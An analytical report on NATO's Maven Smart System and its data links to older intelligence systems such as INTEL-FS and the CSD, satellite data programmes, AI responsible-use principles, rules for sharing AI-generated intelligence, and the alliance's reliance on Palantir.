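NATO's main AI system, Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO), exchanges data with INTEL-FS, according to an officer who works on it. MSS NATO could probably run without INTEL-FS, but its users would lose access to some of NATO's own intelligence records. The public evidence of a connection is weaker for the alliance's other AI and satellite projects.

"Depend" can mean several things. If an analyst asks an AI tool which ships visited a harbour last month, the tool might use the same drone video as the CSD but get its own copy from the country that filmed it. It might instead fetch the video from the CSD through a working connection, or it might be unable to answer when the CSD is down. A list of interfaces would be enough to establish a connection, but showing that one tool can't work without another would take a detailed technical description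 or an actual failure.

### What NATO bought

NCIA finalised the purchase of MSS NATO from the US company Palantir on 25 March 2025, for use by Allied Command Operations. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the procurement took only six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. By comparison, Spiral 2 of INTEL-FS took more than 20 months just from the invitation to bid to the kick-off meeting.

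One reason for the speed was the lack of competition. The allies agreed to buy from a single source, as Rozouvan (2025) reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. A representative of SHAPE, the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, said that Maven was already in use in nine NATO countries. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

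The system brings together data from many sources and lets staff analyse it with AI, including large language models. NCIA expected it to help staff combine intelligence, choose targets, plan, and follow events in the field. The US military's version has a similar role. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the American think tank CSIS, describes it as a platform for intelligence and targeting that draws on many data feeds.

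NATO first used the system in an exercise in May 2025. That August, the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO's largest exercises, hosted training for more than 100 people. It also reported that NCIA's data engineers and programmers helped develop the system. By March 2026, SHAPE and the joint force command in Brunssum had the software, and the command in Norfolk was due to start integrating it in April or May, according to Rozouvan's (2026) *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May*.

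On 22 June 2026, MSS NATO reached "full technical operational capability". NCIA confirmed in a letter that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The command still had to extend the system to the rest of its subordinate headquarters, so the capability was full only in the technical sense. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared MSS NATO for the alliance's classified network.

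Colonel Arnel David, who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven, said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that the system now has more than 10,000 users. Staff have also built about 50 applications on it. The most specific public example of its use is the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, where it automated some of the scripting and the responses of the opposing forces. That saves work, but it is limited evidence of how well the system combines real intelligence.

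### The connection to INTEL-FS

The best evidence of a link comes from Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, Task Force Maven's chief of AI, who told SIGNAL Media that the task force's infrastructure moves and combines data between NATO's joint targeting system, INTEL-FS and JOC Watch. Operations centres use JOC Watch to log events.

This supports the claim that the two systems are connected, but it is one sentence in an interview. It doesn't establish how much data moves, whether MSS NATO can add records to INTEL-FS or only read them, or which version of INTEL-FS is involved. The version matters because a link to the old Spiral 1 database would need rebuilding when NCIA retires that database, while Spiral 2's API should make a connection easier to maintain.

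The evidence for a link to the CSD is weaker. Neither NCIA's announcement of the purchase nor SHAPE's announcement of the June milestone mentions the CSD. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that David said MSS NATO complies with STANAG 4774 and 4778. Those standards cover security labels and how to attach them to data, whereas CSD servers follow STANAG 4559. MSS NATO may support STANAG 4559 too, since David also claimed more generally that it complies with NATO's agreements.

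NCOP, NATO's older shared-picture tool, is better documented. A tender paper by NATO (2022) lists separate NCOP interfaces for INTEL-FS and the CSD. MSS NATO might therefore receive CSD data indirectly if it takes data from NCOP. David said the task force had integrated 15 systems in less than a year, but AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) does not list them.

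MSS NATO would almost certainly keep running without INTEL-FS. David pointed out in NITECH, NCIA's magazine, that US commands had used Maven for several years before NATO adopted it. NATO also expected to begin using its own version within 30 days of announcing the purchase, which left little time to connect it closely to INTEL-FS first. But MSS NATO's answers could get worse without INTEL-FS. If INTEL-FS holds the only record of why a headquarters asked about a ship and what analysts concluded, a user might see the ship's position but not the assessment.

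Over time, INTEL-FS may come to depend on MSS NATO rather than the other way around. In 2025, Allied Command Operations described MSS NATO as a way to share data from older systems, which suggests that it sits on top of them. Staff have since started building their own applications on it. If they also begin writing and approving intelligence reports there, INTEL-FS could become mainly a store of records, which would affect how much NATO gets out of Spiral 2.

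### Satellite data

The satellite programme APSS supplies data for AI tools but is not an AI tool itself. In March 2024, NCIA wrote that the programme "will use JISR architectures and applications", which is good evidence that APSS was planned to connect to the agency's surveillance software. NCIA did not name INTEL-FS or the CSD.

APSS reached initial operational capability on 4 December 2025, with 18 participating countries. NCIA supplies the digital infrastructure, data integration and user interface, according to its *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability* (2025). Brigadier General David Andreassen, the intelligence chief at Allied Command Operations, said space data was now part of the command's tasking and analysis. INTEL-FS is the software for managing that work, so APSS is likely connected to it, but the announcement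 doesn't mention INTEL-FS.

MSS NATO may also be able to use APSS data without going through older systems such as the CSD. In Breaking Defense's *NATO investing $728M in new space capabilities, including a new ‘data lake’* (2025), Colonel Jonathan Whitaker, chief of staff of NATO's space command, said that APSS would deliver finished products directly into the Allied Exchange Environment (AXE), a large store that different programs could draw on. AXE has the same data structure as the US Space Force's Unified Data Library but is separate from it and, unlike the library, can hold intelligence. Whitaker said that connecting AXE to NATO's wider mission networks would help enable tools such as Maven.

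A newer project, the Global Data Marketplace, deals mostly with a different kind of data. NATO and the US Space Force launched it on 17 November 2026, and NATO (2026) expects it to speed up the purchase of commercial data, products and services. According to Felstead (2026), in *NATO Edge 2026*, it is mainly for space domain awareness, meaning knowledge of what is in orbit and what it is doing. It had 222 companies from 17 allied countries at launch, and NATO expected to place its first orders before the end of the year.

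NCIA is the marketplace's contracting authority and technical integrator. A NATO version of the Unified Data Library brings the data together, and NATO keeps control of it. This sounds much like AXE, though Felstead does not connect the two. The marketplace is a way of buying data, so it is not evidence that any AI tool depends on INTEL-FS or the CSD. An analyst watching a harbour might want to know when a hostile satellite will pass overhead, but would rarely need the rest of the data.

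### Research and prototypes

In the same statement from March 2024, NCIA wrote that its JISR Centre was expanding into the "research and application" of machine learning and sensor fusion in all its work. Sensor fusion combines several sensors' readings into one estimate, as when a radar and a microphone both detect the same drone. The agency did not name a machine-learning product that intelligence staff were using.

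Allegra Murra, an engineer in the JISR team, told NITECH that at naval exercises in Portugal in 2025 the team connected radars, cameras, acoustic sensors and radio detectors through a common data format called SAPIENT. The radar on the Spanish ship *Cantabria* lacked data about the ship's own motion, which it needed to locate drones accurately. The team and the radar company's engineers wrote a script to estimate the motion and feed the estimate to the radar.

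Connecting sensors like this is a necessary step towards fusion, but Murra did not describe any machine learning. SAPIENT is also separate from the standard behind the CSD. The exercise therefore shows practical progress in connecting sensors but no dependence on either of the older systems.

Allied Command Transformation is developing a more ambitious tool, MEDUSA, to combine data from drones, radars and other sensors. The software is meant to detect degraded or faked inputs and show users how confident they can be in the result. According to the command's *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (March 2026), MEDUSA was still in development, with a first validation planned by the summer and a final one in live exercises.

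### What good records can and can't do

The older systems could still help AI tools by supplying well-organised data. In NITECH, David argues that AI applications understand structure rather than context or meaning. MSS NATO therefore has an "ontology", its equivalent of INTEL-FS's information model. The ontology can, for example, classify a jet as an air platform with certain weapons.

In the harbour example, one database might list the cargo ship by name and another by registration number, while a third has only a video of it at the pier. A common structure lets software link these records, which it might otherwise treat as three different ships, and find out where else the ship has been.

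David also emphasises "data lineage", a record of where each piece of information came from and what has happened to it since. Two analysts may both report that the ship is carrying missile parts, which looks like confirmation. If the lineage record shows that both relied on the same drone video, the two reports rest on only one observation.

None of this guarantees that the data is correct, current or complete. If someone linked the video to the wrong ship, an AI tool could build a convincing history of the wrong ship. An old record with perfect metadata can still describe a ship that left last week. If an ally never shared its photograph of the crates, better standards can't supply the missing information, and a language model may write a fluent answer without indicating that anything is missing.

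The errors that NCIA expected in the existing INTEL-FS records therefore matter beyond INTEL-FS. Someone who sees an unreliable date in an AI-generated summary probably won't know that it is unreliable, though an analyst who knows the original file might.

### Rules for sharing AI-generated intelligence

NATO also lacks some of the rules it needs for sharing what these tools produce. Major General Paul Lynch, its deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, told a conference in Colorado on 4 May 2026 that allies shared commercial data through "exceptions and workarounds" (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*). Lynch called for new policies on data use, classification guides, contract frameworks and rules on releasability.

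AI makes this harder because a recipient needs to know how reliable a report is as well as who may see it. *NATO's GEOINT Imperative* (Zoldi, 2026) recounts Lynch's example of two countries' AI models that analyse images and send contradictory reports to the same headquarters. The models were trained on different data and rely on different assumptions. The commander has to decide which report to believe and how far to trust it.

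A release marking doesn't help with that decision. Lynch wanted NATO to agree on how countries train and document their models, how they label AI-assisted products, and what level of confidence is good enough for a given use. The two accounts differ on whether Lynch wanted a common model. Wentling reports that Lynch wanted one common AI model and interface, while Zoldi describes common documentation for models and common interfaces. Zoldi's version fits the example better and would be easier for governments to accept, since each could keep its own model.

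Lynch also said that when allies failed to combine intelligence well, the cause was almost never a failure to collect it. In early 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, approvals that should have taken weeks took days because the people involved knew and trusted each other. New rules could make such speed depend less on personal contacts, but Lynch did not expect policy documents to replace those contacts.

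### Principles of responsible use

NATO does have general rules for AI. It adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024 to take account of generative AI, as the Joint Warfare Centre notes. The strategy has six principles of responsible use:

- *Lawfulness:* AI must comply with national and international law.
- *Responsibility and accountability:* people use judgement and remain answerable for what the system does.
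- *Explainability and traceability:* people can understand and review how the system reaches its results.
- *Reliability:* each system has a defined purpose, and its developers test it for that purpose.
- *Governability:* people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- *Bias mitigation:* developers and users take steps to reduce unintended bias.

The clearest public examples of NATO applying these principles involve traceability and control over data. David's description of data lineage closely fits the principle of traceability. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that if a country supplies a commercial image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can tag its metadata so that MSS NATO keeps it out of targeting work. This is safer than relying on every user to remember the condition, but somebody still has to add the right tag.

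Evidence on reliability and bias is weaker. The Security Accreditation Board's approval allows the system to handle classified information but does not show that its answers are accurate. SHAPE's announcement of the June milestone gives no error rates.

### Mistakes, human judgement and Palantir

Some of the caution about errors comes from inside NATO. In March 2026, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of the joint force command in Norfolk, told Rozouvan that NATO was "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do. He wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints and urged care over how data goes in and comes out.

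David responds to the risk of errors by saying that lineage lets analysts and commanders check the data behind a recommendation. That should help when the data is bad, but it helps less when the model misreads good data. If a model mistakes drainpipes for missile parts in a clear photograph, for instance, someone has to look at the photograph to catch the error.

Speed may make that less likely. AFCEA cites reports that the US version of Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or roughly one every 86 seconds. That average indicates how fast people may have to work with such a system, but not how carefully anyone checked the targets, since staff may have prepared many of them in advance.

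Lubecke wants machines to exchange data directly and people to step in only when they have to, while keeping enough control to change the outcome if a fight is going badly. The Joint Warfare Centre (2026) is more cautious about AI in exercise planning. Its staff use feedback from users to decide where AI can speed up the work and where the work needs "a human touch". Exercise planners can find this out by trial and error, but targeting staff need to settle it beforehand. Neither Lubecke nor the Centre explains which decisions NATO reserves for people.

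Reliance on Palantir has caused more public argument. AFCEA cites reports that the Dutch House of Representatives called for an alternative to the company within two years. France was testing its own AI-powered command system, Arcadia. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French army, questioned whether to adopt Maven "blindly".

David replies that NATO has full sovereignty over the system because it owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls all software updates. Fiona Bradley, a deployment strategist at Palantir, told SIGNAL Media that the alliance owns the MSS NATO software and that Palantir does not own its customers' data. These replies largely address the fear that Palantir could take NATO's intelligence. They don't establish whether NATO could maintain the software, or hire another company to do so, if Palantir stopped supporting it.

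NATO can add other suppliers' products to the system. It supports AI models from France's Mistral and America's Meta. The task force has integrated tools from companies in France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom, and has selected ten new prototypes from 425 applications to NATO's innovation accelerator. This makes NATO less reliant on Palantir for individual tools, but it also increases NATO's reliance on the underlying platform, because NATO would have to move every added application if it left.

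NCIA is using a more competitive process to select its next system for commanding air operations. It awarded contracts to Anduril, Palantir and Athea, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*. The agency will test all three products in NATO environments before the alliance chooses one for the long term.
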